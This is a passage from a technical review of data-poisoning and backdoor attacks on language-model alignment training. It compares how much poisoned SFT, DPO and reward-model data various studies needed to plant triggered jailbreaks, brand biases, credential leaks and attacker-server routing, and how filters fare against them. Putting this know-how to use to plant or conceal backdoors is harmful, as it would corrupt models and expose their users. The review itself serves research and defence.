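We can repeat the simplified PPO calculation for DPO. As before, $h = \sigma(\theta)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, and the only alternative is a refusal. Under PPO, the update to $\theta$ was nearly zero when $h$ was small.

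Under DPO, a poisoned comparison lists the harmful answer as chosen and the refusal as rejected. Since $\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \theta$, the DPO loss for that comparison is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, and the push on $\theta$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

At the start of training, $\theta$ equals $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and the push is $\beta/2$, whatever the value of $h$. A model that almost never gives the harmful answer gets the same push as one that gives it half the time, because the dataset supplies the text. With β at 0.1, the value in most of these experiments, the push weakens by less than a quarter as $h$ rises from 1% to 50%.

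In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove that, for a simplified class of language models, flipping one label under DPO shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, no matter what the model has learned so far. They find a similar rule for simple reward models, so a flip is not inherently stronger under DPO. However, under DPO the flip changes the language model's own probabilities.

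Pathmanathan and colleagues similarly suspect that learning in two stages may protect PPO from efficient attacks. Their evidence is thin. They rely on Rando and Tramèr's finding that careful selection gave no consistent advantage, and leave it to future work to look for an equally good selection method for PPO. The preprint also compares the two methods directly at 10% random poison and finds similar damage, whereas the calculation above predicts that DPO should be easier to attack with random poison too. Results on newer models fit the prediction better. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% success with 2% random poison under DPO, while their reward-model attack on PPO had failed at 5%.

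### The same poison in 22 models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO for one epoch. One of their attacks aims to make the model mention a particular name or subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) whenever the trigger appears. They poisoned 3% of the comparisons in an Anthropic dataset, using another language model to add the name or subject to the preferred answer. This attacker writes answers as well as prompts, which a hired rater usually can't do. Attack success is the increase in the percentage of answers that mention the name or subject, compared with a clean model.

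The average success rate over the four targets ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Size does not explain the spread, since larger models were mostly easier to poison in the Qwen-2.5 family and harder in the Yi family. Yi-1.5-9B included the names in fewer than 10% of its answers even when trained for five epochs instead of one.

A model's resistance also depends on the trigger and the attacker's goal. Llama 3 8B mentioned Trump in 86% of triggered answers but Tesla in only 6%. When Fu and colleagues replaced the trigger, an ordinary conversational phrase, with a word that looked out of place, the figure for Tesla rose to 97%. A model that seems to tolerate 3% poison may therefore not tolerate it with a different trigger or goal.

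Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the name's frequency $f$ rises roughly in a straight line with the rate ε. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,\varepsilon - 7.41,$$

with ε written as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The line starts at 0.06% of answers with no poison and reaches 4.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%. It cannot hold indefinitely, and the corresponding line for Trump passes 100% before the rate reaches 3%.

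A curve like this has no natural threshold, so the "tolerable" rate depends on how many bad answers a developer will accept. Fu and colleagues conclude that even minimal poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, which is true in relative terms. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the fitted line puts the frequency of Tesla at 0.12%, double the natural rate but still only about one answer in 800. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the most susceptible model, the line for Trump gives 0.7% at the same poisoning rate. Half a percent was clearly not enough for these attacks, but they used randomly chosen poison, so they don't contradict the result for selected poison.

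Their other attack was more dependable. It swapped the labels on 5% of the comparisons in a different dataset to make triggered answers worse in one respect. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points across all 22 models, although honesty fell by at most 12. In a similar attack on Llama 2 7B, Chowdhury and colleagues' noise-corrected loss lowered average attack success only from 30.0 to 28.6.

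### Preferring an answer without producing it

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned a tenth of the comparisons in a small DPO experiment, with surprisingly little effect. The experiment appears in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which is mainly about attackers who hide backdoors in data that raises a model's benchmark scores. In the DPO experiment, the trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view.

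After one epoch of DPO with 10% poisoned data, Pythia-2.8B gave the negative view in 30% of its answers to new questions about AI and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%, both up from 1%. Yet the share of poisoned training pairs in which the model assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.

The DPO loss makes this combination possible because it depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose a model gives the poisoned answer with probability 0.1% and the plain answer with probability 1%. Training could cut the plain answer to 0.01% and leave the poisoned one at 0.1%. The model would then be ten times as likely to give the poisoned answer as the plain one, but would still give it only once in a thousand replies. The probability taken from the plain answer would go to other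 possible replies. The calculation for DPO above could not show this because it allowed only two answers, so the harmful answer had to gain whatever probability the refusal lost.

Training can even lower the probability of the preferred answer while the loss falls steadily, an effect that *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both dropped sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data, and identifies similarity between the two answers as an important cause. The answers in each poisoned pair in the AI experiment were similar by design, so displacement is a plausible reason for the low success rates. However, Wu, Hong and colleagues report only which answer was more probable, not whether the poisoned answer's own probability rose or fell.

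Wu, Hong and colleagues offer DPO's focus on relative preference only as a possible cause. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned the preference for the training pairs without extending it to other questions about AI. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it measured preferences on the training pairs and behaviour on new prompts. Testing the preference on new pairs would help to separate the two explanations. Each model was also run only once, which makes the gap between 30% and 7% hard to interpret.

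Other experiments support the distinction between preferring a response and producing it. Poison in the SFT data acts directly on what the model writes. When Fu and colleagues moved their name-dropping attack from DPO to SFT, average success rose from 3.6% to 86% on the small model Phi-2 and from 43% to 95% on Llama 3 8B. Wu, Hong and colleagues used SFT in their main experiments and reached success rates of 82% to 100% with between 2% and 10% poison. The gap between preference and output also exists without an attacker. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model can improve on the DPO loss while raters would prefer its answers less often.

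Spillover can also help the attacker. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which a training step that raised the probability of a preferred answer also raised that of answers with a similar meaning. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can benefit from this more than one who needs a specific opinion or brand name. The first attacker may only need to make refusals less likely, since many of the replies that replace them will comply with the request. This may be why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed so much less poison than Wu, Hong and colleagues, although the Pathmanathan team also trained for longer and chose its comparisons.

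### Who could use half a percent

The half-percent result shows that a small, well-chosen set of comparisons can do damage that would otherwise require several times as many. To choose them, the attacker needs the complete clean dataset, a copy of the model and the means to train it. The attacker must then be able to alter any comparison in the dataset.

A hired rater can't choose which comparisons to poison from the whole dataset. A rater on a team of 40 who judges a random 2.5% of the comparisons would handle only about five of the 212 that matter most. The ranking also can't be computed until the raters have finished, because it depends on the complete dataset. The figures for random poison are therefore the relevant ones for a group of raters who can add triggers but can't see the rest of the data. Those figures are 4% to 5% in these experiments and 2% in the newer one by Sanderson and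 colleagues.

Someone who compiles or hosts a preference dataset is in a much better position, but still has to guess which model the developer will train. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top half-percent, so an attack prepared on one model might sometimes work on another.

Careful selection may also make poison easier to detect. When 5% of Mistral's data was poisoned, Pathmanathan and colleagues tried discarding the tenth of the comparisons that were easiest for the model to fit. This removed about 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the random poison. Discarding the hardest tenth, a more common defence, failed against both.

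An attacker may need even less than half a percent. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that an existing label-flipping attack can often be modified to achieve the same effect with fewer flips. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that handle images by changing only the pictures, too slightly for people to notice, and leaving every label correct. They reached up to 98% success with 2% of the data poisoned. In Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), *Pick Your Poison*, which concerns SFT, success on Llama 3 8B ranged from 3% to 80% with the same number of poisoned examples, depending only on which ones the attacker used. A developer who tests a model with randomly chosen poisoned examples could therefore judge it safe at a poisoning rate high enough for a better-informed attacker to succeed.

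## Corrupting two training stages at once

A developer may buy example answers for SFT from one supplier and comparisons from another, and an attacker may corrupt the data from both. Most of the tolerances described so far come from experiments that poisoned one dataset and kept the rest clean. One exception is the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for a backdoor to survive PPO, since they had also poisoned the SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned each stage alone and then both together. Some of their models resisted the backdoor when only the SFT data or only the reward model's data was poisoned, but acquired it when both were.

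### A separate poisoning rate for each stage

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B). Each model went through SFT and then either DPO or PPO. The SFT data consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal example, the researchers added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

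The attack on DPO and the reward model repeated Rando and Tramèr's on a random share of the same roughly 42,500 Anthropic comparisons. PPO again reused the triggered prompts.

A contractor who writes example answers and also judges comparisons for the same developer could carry out both attacks.

Success rates come from 250 held-out harmful requests with the trigger attached. An attack counted as successful on a request if the model agreed to help, even if it only offered help and gave no harmful content. At a rate of 100%, the model refused none of the requests, but some of its answers may still have been harmless. A clean reward model also scored how harmful the answers were.

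### What the models withstood one stage at a time

When 2% of the SFT refusal examples (90) were poisoned, the models complied with more than 90% of triggered requests straight after SFT. Clean DPO or clean PPO then cut the rate to almost zero at every model size. On Qwen3 1.7B, even 4% SFT poison had no effect after clean DPO. The clean comparisons didn't contain the trigger, so learning to refuse ordinary harmful requests must have carried over to triggered ones.

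Poisoning only the reward model also failed, even at a rate of 5%. Poisoning only DPO worked, and on Qwen3 1.7B a rate of 1.5% was enough for 92.8% success.

Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which every attacker looks negligible when tested alone. This fits the SFT and reward-model attackers but is a poor description of the DPO attacker, who succeeds with a poisoning rate of 1.5% even when the SFT data is clean.

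### What happened when both stages contained poison

In the DPO pipeline, a little SFT poison reduced the amount of DPO poison needed. The table gives the approximate number of corrupted examples that each combination requires for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Share of SFT refusal examples | Share of DPO comparisons | Corrupted examples in total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
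| 0 | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 447 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat corrupting 0.5% of the SFT data and 1% of the DPO data as the same budget as corrupting 1.5% of the DPO data alone. But the SFT rate is a share of the 4,500 refusal examples, so one percentage point is 45 examples, while one percentage point of the DPO data is about 425 comparisons. As a share of all 24,500 SFT examples, the 0.5% would be 0.09%.

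Counting corrupted examples strengthens the paper's main result, because the split attack did better than the DPO-only attack with 30% fewer of them. It also weakens another comparison, in which the paper describes 2% plus 0.5% as a larger total budget that reached only 60.8%. That attack used about a third fewer corrupted examples than the one that reached 100%, so its lower success is not surprising.

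In the PPO pipeline, the attack needed poison in both the SFT data and the reward model's training data. On Llama 3 8B, the clean reward model scored triggered answers visibly lower than ordinary ones only when both were poisoned. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (22 examples) was enough for a clear difference.

Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack, even with 2% of the SFT data and 10% of the reward-model data poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to its small size, since the larger models were all vulnerable. The explanation is plausible but rests on one small model. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but both are much larger than Qwen3 1.7B.

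### Why the poisons add under DPO and multiply under PPO

The simplified calculations from the earlier sections explain most of this pattern. Let $h = \sigma(\theta)$ again be the probability that the model answers a triggered prompt harmfully, with refusal as the only alternative. SFT poison raises $\theta$ directly. Raising $h$ from 1% to 90% means raising $\theta$ from about −4.6 to 2.2.

DPO's initial push on $\theta$ does not depend on $h$, so DPO poison adds to the head start from SFT poison. Either kind of poison could in principle be enough alone, but an attacker who uses both needs less of each. The training curves for Qwen3 1.7B fit this account, since the split attack reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training than the attack with 1.5% DPO poison alone.

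Under PPO, the push toward the harmful answer was the product $\varepsilon\,h(1-h)\,g$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with the trigger and $g$ is the reward model's preference for the harmful answer. The push is near zero if any factor is. Clean SFT data leaves $h$ close to zero. If the comparisons are clean, no PPO prompt contains the trigger, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and nothing offsets the training on ordinary refusals.

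When both datasets contain poison, all three factors are sizeable. At $h = 90\%$, the factor $h(1-h)$ is 0.09, nine times its value at 1%. If training on ordinary prompts starts to lower $h$, this factor grows, reaching 0.25 when $h$ is one half, so the push back towards harmful answers gets stronger at first. This can help a backdoor persist if $h$ is above one half when PPO begins. If $h$ starts near zero, the push may be too weak for the backdoor to develop at all.

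The distance penalty also helps the attacker here because its reference copy, the SFT model, now contains the backdoor. On triggered prompts, the penalty therefore discourages a return to refusal.

Experiments without an attacker also suggest that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model already does. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems amplified one pattern from a small model's pretraining data and suppressed the others. Poisoned SFT data teaches the model a pattern that reinforcement learning with the corrupted reward model can then amplify.

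The tolerable share of malicious data at one stage depends on how much poison is in the other, so a developer would have to test combinations. Suppose a developer trains Llama 3 8B on clean SFT data, poisons 5% of the comparisons and sees no backdoor after PPO. The pipeline still wouldn't tolerate 5% malicious comparisons if 22 of the 24,500 SFT examples came from the same attacker.

### Attackers who do not share a trigger

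All the combined attacks above used the same trigger in both stages, which implies a single attacker or a coordinated group. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who don't know about each other and use different triggers. They trained Llama 3 8B with 1% of the SFT data and 1% of the DPO data poisoned. The clean reward model gave answers to ordinary prompts an average score of 1.14. The DPO attacker's trigger lowered the average to −5.23, while the SFT attacker's trigger lowered it only to 0.44. Using both triggers at once had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone.

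In the PPO version, with 1% SFT poison and 3% reward-model poison, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward-model trigger had almost none. The lower rate may explain part of this, since the successful combined attack used 5%. Still, neither experiment suggests that uncoordinated attackers with different triggers help each other much, and the danger comes mainly from one attacker who can poison two datasets.

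### A clean stage in between

Some pipelines run DPO between SFT and PPO, and clean data at that stage can protect the model from a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's training data in every run. When the SFT data was poisoned but the DPO data was clean, DPO largely removed the backdoor, and PPO with the corrupted reward model did not restore it. When the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor survived into PPO, whether or not the SFT data was also poisoned.

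This result bears on their claim that clean preference training only "deactivates" an SFT backdoor. They base the claim on the backdoor persisting when the preference data is also poisoned. But the model never went through clean preference training in those runs, so the runs can't show that a backdoor would survive it in hidden form. The three-stage experiment tests the claim more directly, and in it a corrupted reward model failed to revive the backdoor after clean DPO.

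Clean DPO doesn't remove every kind of backdoor, however. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours in separate models by poisoning 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the stage before SFT. After clean SFT and DPO, the jailbreak backdoor did not make the models measurably less safe, but the other three behaviours survived: producing gibberish, repeating the private prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact in comparisons. The later training opposed the jailbreak directly because it included many examples of refusing harmful requests. This may not be the whole explanation, because the models with the jailbreak often responded to the trigger with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer.

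A newer experiment has less of this problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, but their models later became agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The trigger, an ordinary-looking string in a file path, made the agent run the attacker's program. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after clean reinforcement learning. This lenient count raises the rates, since the attack had to work only once in 32 attempts at a prompt. The DPO data came from the same Anthropic collection that removed the SFT backdoor in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. That data teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, which has little to do with which command an agent runs during an ordinary task.

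Where the attacker put the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining, mostly as ordinary documents that presented the trigger and command as fact, whereas an SFT backdoor depends on a few dozen example answers. No experiment here varies the poison's location independently of the planted behaviour.

### When clean reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Lai and colleagues found the opposite of what happened under clean PPO. They used poisoned SFT examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send a user's question to a server run by the attacker and use the server's reply. After SFT, the models did so in at most 0.2% of cases. After reinforcement learning on clean data, the rate on the training questions rose to nearly 100% for Qwen and about 98% for Haiku, although three repeat runs on Haiku reached only 40% to 65%. On questions from other datasets,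 the rate reached about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

The results differ because the planted behaviour earns a higher reward here. The attacker's server returned correct answers, which the training rewarded. In one Qwen run, accuracy rose from 44% to 97% as the share of questions sent to the server rose from 2% to 97%. In the PPO formula, $g$ was positive without any tampering. For harmful answers, $g$ is negative under a clean reward model, because the model scores them below refusals. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress planted behaviours that reduce reward.

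A higher reward helps the attacker only if the behaviour occurs during training. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples had no trigger, so the behaviour could appear on any question. In another version, the attacker chose a trigger phrase that already recurs in common training questions, so the clean data alone activated the backdoor. On new questions with the trigger, Haiku called the server 73% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with about 7% without it. The clean PPO data in the two-stage experiments could not do this, because its prompts never contained the trigger.

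The initial strength of the backdoor also matters. On Qwen, the rate of the behaviour stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and then climbed quickly, as expected if the push depends on how often the behaviour already occurs. A model trained with a lower SFT poisoning rate of 2% did not develop the behaviour within the same 600 steps. The version without a trigger needed about 3,000 poisoned examples on Qwen, while the version with a trigger needed only a few dozen on Qwen and nine on Haiku.

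Clean reinforcement learning may also leave a backdoor roughly unchanged. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested three programming agents that leaked credentials whenever they saw a trigger. Clean SFT cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Clean reinforcement learning then changed it by no more than one percentage point in the main test. The reward depended on fixing software faults, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged the leak. In a second test, one agent's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test cases this could be chance.

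In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the reward came from checking answers against a key, not from raters. Sanderson and colleagues regard such training as robust to preference poisoning because it uses no preference labels. However, in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a jailbreak through the training data without changing the checker. The same logic should apply when the reward comes from honest raters. If an attacker used SFT to plant a habit that raters like, the raters' honest comparisons could strengthen it, and the attacker would not need to corrupt any of them.

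Rewarding one behaviour can also teach a model an unrelated one. In another test, the attacker's server added an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers and asked the model to copy it. Copying it earned no reward, but Qwen learned to do so along with giving the answers. On new questions about which printer to buy, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the bias remained even when the model did not contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement and did not develop the bias, but it remained vulnerable to the attack that sent users' questions to the server.

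## Steady biases planted without a secret trigger

Qwen's bias towards one brand of 3D printer affected anyone who asked it about printers, without a trigger. An attacker can use preference comparisons to plant a similar bias on purpose. Such a bias is more valuable to an advertiser or a campaigner than a backdoor because it reaches every user, but any tester could also notice it.

The first measurements of how many corrupted comparisons it takes to plant a steady bias came out between November 2023 and April 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They range from 0.3% of the dataset to more than 10%, depending mostly on how much the honest comparisons cover the attacker's subject.

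### Praise for a chosen name

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen name and either praise or criticize it. They ran 24 attacks, covering both tones for six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, on two datasets. The attacker adds complete preference pairs to a public dataset. To create them, a second language model rewrote good answers to mention the name. In at least half of the added pairs, the rewritten answer was labeled better than one that honest raters had rejected. The other pairs teach the reward model which tone to prefer.

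The attack added 2,000 pairs to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%) and 3,500 pairs to 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes (1%). The rewritten answers also went into the SFT data, so the attack corrupts two training stages.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling instead of PPO. The 11-billion-parameter language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the language model on the picks. They did this three times. For six of the attacks, the table shows the share of test prompts whose top-scoring answer mentioned the name in the intended tone.

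| Dataset and goal | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, praise Coca-Cola | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Anthropic, praise refugees | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Anthropic, criticize Shell | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Anthropic, criticize Pfizer | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Reddit, praise Pfizer | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Reddit, praise Coca-Cola | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

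Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share tends to rise and reaches at least 10% after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. All six attempts at praise on the Anthropic data ended above 99%. Five of the six failures were attempts at criticism.

A short calculation shows why the share can climb so fast. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of the model's answers mention the name and that the reward model always prefers a mention. The best of 32 answers then contains one with probability

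$$1-(1-h)^{32},$$

which is 28% when $h$ is 1% and 81% when $h$ is 5%. Training on those answers raises $h$ before the next round. If $h$ starts at 0.1%, the probability is only 3%, and an imperfect reward model may never get the process going. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if more than 5.3% of the top answers already contained the intended mention after SFT.

A steady bias also avoids the weak push that a rare trigger gets in PPO, because every prompt is an opportunity.

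An attacker who doesn't mind whether the model praises or criticizes the name needs fewer pairs. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left out the pairs that teach tone, adding 1,000 pairs to the Anthropic data (2.3%) or 2,000 to the Reddit data (0.6%) was enough to make the reward model score the rewritten answer above the original good answer at least 98% of the time. The reward model also scored critical mentions above the original, so a company that used this smaller set to promote its product could end up spreading criticism of it. This test covered only the reward model.

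Answers naming competitors also received some of the extra reward. When the researchers swapped the name for a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the Anthropic reward models still preferred the rewritten answer 64% of the time, down from 88%. A clean reward model preferred the rewritten answers with the original names only 22% of the time.

### How hard the honest comparisons push back

The honest comparisons contained almost no information about these names. Suppose that the reward model gives an answer $w$ extra points for mentioning a brand. A comparison affects $w$ only if one answer mentions the brand and the other doesn't. If 30 of 44,000 honest comparisons are of this kind and an attacker adds 1,000 more, the attacker's share of the comparisons that affect $w$ is 97%.

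Yang and colleagues prove a related result for label flips under a simplified form of DPO. Let $g$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the model the attacker wants, which measures how strongly the honest comparisons would pull training away from that model. One flip can offset at most $2\beta$ of that pull, so the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. If the honest comparisons pull twice as hard, this minimum doubles. The true number can be much higher, because the flips available in a given dataset may not add up to a push in the right direction.

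Honest comparisons contain much more information about length than about a brand, since two answers nearly always differ in length. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who wants longer answers, which cost more because commercial services charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). The attacker can see the whole dataset and choose which labels to flip, but can't change anything else. Flipping 5% of 330,000 comparisons about harmlessness (about 16,500) raised the average answer length of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens after PPO. The attack failed at 1% and needed about 3% to work.

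The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. The attack therefore removed the preference for shorter answers but created no overall preference for longer ones. PPO training with the poisoned model still made answers a third longer.

Length correlates with many qualities that raters care about, such as detail, warnings and repetition, so a reward model can easily attribute their effect to length. In the published examples from the poisoned model, the longer answers refuse a dangerous request and then repeat the reasons several times. Whether honest raters prefer longer or shorter answers also depends on what they were asked to judge. In the two datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues used, always choosing the longer answer would match the honest label 59% and 62% of the time. On data like that, an attacker who wanted longer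 answers would push the reward model in the same direction as the honest raters.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the model use exclamation marks, which people judging harmlessness have little reason to care about. With 5% of the labels flipped, exclamation marks appeared in 76.3% of answers, up from 1.7%.

Resistance from honest raters only partly explains why criticism was harder to plant than praise. On the Anthropic data, a clean reward model preferred the rewritten answer to the original 31% of the time when the rewrite praised the name and 14% when it criticized the name. On the Reddit data, the clean model slightly favoured criticism, but criticism was still harder to plant. Another likely reason is that the language model rarely produced criticism. After SFT, critical mentions were less common than praise in 11 of the 12 combinations of name and dataset, so the reward model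 had fewer of them to select.

### Moving one item up or down the ranking

Wu and colleagues took the item that a clean reward model scored lowest, the hardest one to promote, and tried to raise it to the top. They also tried to demote the item with the highest score. For promotion, success is the share of other items that the target ranks above after the attack, so 50% means that the worst item has moved to the middle. The table shows promotion results for the best attack in each domain.

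| What the comparisons are about | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | up to nearly 50% |

In the robot tasks, honest labels always favor the movement with the higher simulator score. They all count against the attacker's goal, so flipping 10% of them was not enough to rank the worst movement first. The share needed also depends on the goal, and for Hopper, flipping only 1% was enough to demote the best movement.

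The chatbot dataset was vulnerable for a different reason. It draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so many of its 30,000 comparisons contain identical or nearly identical text. Flipping 0.3% of the labels changes about 90 of them, and the attacker can choose all 90 from comparisons whose answers are close to the target. Flipped labels can then make up a very high share of the comparisons near the target. This result applies to one answer and its near-copies, and a broad change, such as a preference for longer answers, requires flipping more labels.

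The attack's effect also persisted through PPO. For a randomly chosen target, flipping 1% of the labels led the language model to give the attacker's answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiments only once because of their cost.

On the Amazon data, the attack had to flip 10% of the labels to fully succeed against a simple linear reward model, twice the share needed against a neural network. The linear model was almost as accurate as the neural network when trained on honest data.

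Kusaka and colleagues' method for reducing the number of flips could lower these figures. A reward model's scores depend only on certain features of each pair, so different sets of flips can produce identical scores. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, as is common in practice. To simplify the proof, they assume that the features stay fixed during training and that the attacker can change a label's probability by any amount instead of flipping the label outright.

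### What a developer could notice

Like trigger backdoors, steady biases barely change the reward model's accuracy. On the Anthropic data, accuracy on honest test pairs was 71.8% both with and without the added praise and criticism. In the attack on length, accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 69.9% to 69.0%. A modest change in how much the model rewards length reverses the ranking only in pairs whose scores were already close.

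Anyone reading the answers would notice the more extreme biases immediately. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe some of their attacks as over-aggressive because the model mentioned the name in nearly every answer, even when the question was unrelated. An increase in answer length is easy to measure but harder to interpret. Where honest raters favour longer answers, a developer would expect some increase after training and might not look for another cause.

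A patient attacker would settle for a smaller bias, such as making a model recommend one brand in 30% of relevant answers instead of 20%. To distinguish that difference from chance, the developer would need to put about 150 questions on that subject to the model and as many to another model known to be clean. The developer would also need to know which subject to ask about.

Safety tests might detect the attack's side effects. Wang and colleagues say that their attack preserved safety, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. The rise was smaller on a 13-billion-parameter model (4.7% to 5.4%), and there was none on Anthropic's data. A cruder attack, using labels picked at random from those favouring short answers, lengthened answers less and made more of them harmful (13.7%). Careful selection therefore made the attack stronger and harder to notice.

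Searching the training data is more promising when the attacker adds text. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect anomaly filters to miss the rewritten answers because they are so similar to the originals. But every added pair contains the chosen name, so the name appears in about one pair in 23 in the Anthropic data. A simple count of names, which they did not test, might well have exposed the attack. Flipped labels leave no such trace, because the text is genuine.

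Automatic filters did poorly against flips. Wang and colleagues discarded the 5% of comparisons that the model found hardest to fit. This cut the average answer from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, still well above the clean model's 63.1, but the share of harmful answers rose to 12.0%. Honest but difficult comparisons can also be hard to fit, so such a filter may discard useful safety data.

Wu and colleagues tried the same idea, and gave the filter the number of labels the attacker had flipped. They also tested spectral filtering, which looks for comparisons with unusual internal representations, and ALIBI, which adds noise to the labels so that no single label has much influence. None of the three made a significant difference on the chatbot data, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped, probably because the flipped comparisons there resemble one another and agree, so they don't look like errors. ALIBI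 did better on the Amazon data with 10% flipped, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

A second reward model, trained on data from another source, could be a better check. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank answers from their poisoned language models, it rarely picked one that mentioned the name until most of the available answers did. A developer with both reward models could inspect the answers on which they disagree most. The researchers recommend getting the SFT data and the comparisons from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to corrupt both.

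### From a secret word to a type of user

Some backdoors already behave partly like steady biases. In the name-dropping experiments by Fu and colleagues, the trigger was supposed to control when the model mentioned Starbucks, but Llama 2 13B's rate of mentions also changed by 16 percentage points without it. In another test, the trigger was a line stating the current year. They poisoned examples dated 2024 and 2025, and Llama 3 8B became about as unhelpful when the line gave 2026, a year that never appeared in training, as it did for the poisoned years.

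Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, built an attack around this kind of generalization. They trained models to comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry. Users set off this backdoor without knowing it exists, so the attacker doesn't have to give them a trigger phrase. The attack is still conditional, since calm users are meant to get normal answers. They poisoned the data for both SFT and DPO.

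With 1% of the data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests that came with angry sentences it had not seen in training. With 10%, the rate was 85.6%. Only part of this effect came from the link with anger, since models poisoned with a fixed secret word gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 51.2% of the same requests even when the word was absent. The link with anger therefore added 24 percentage points at the lower poisoning rate and 34 at the higher one. The method also worked with PPO, reaching 65.5% on Llama 3.2 3B with 1% of the data poisoned.

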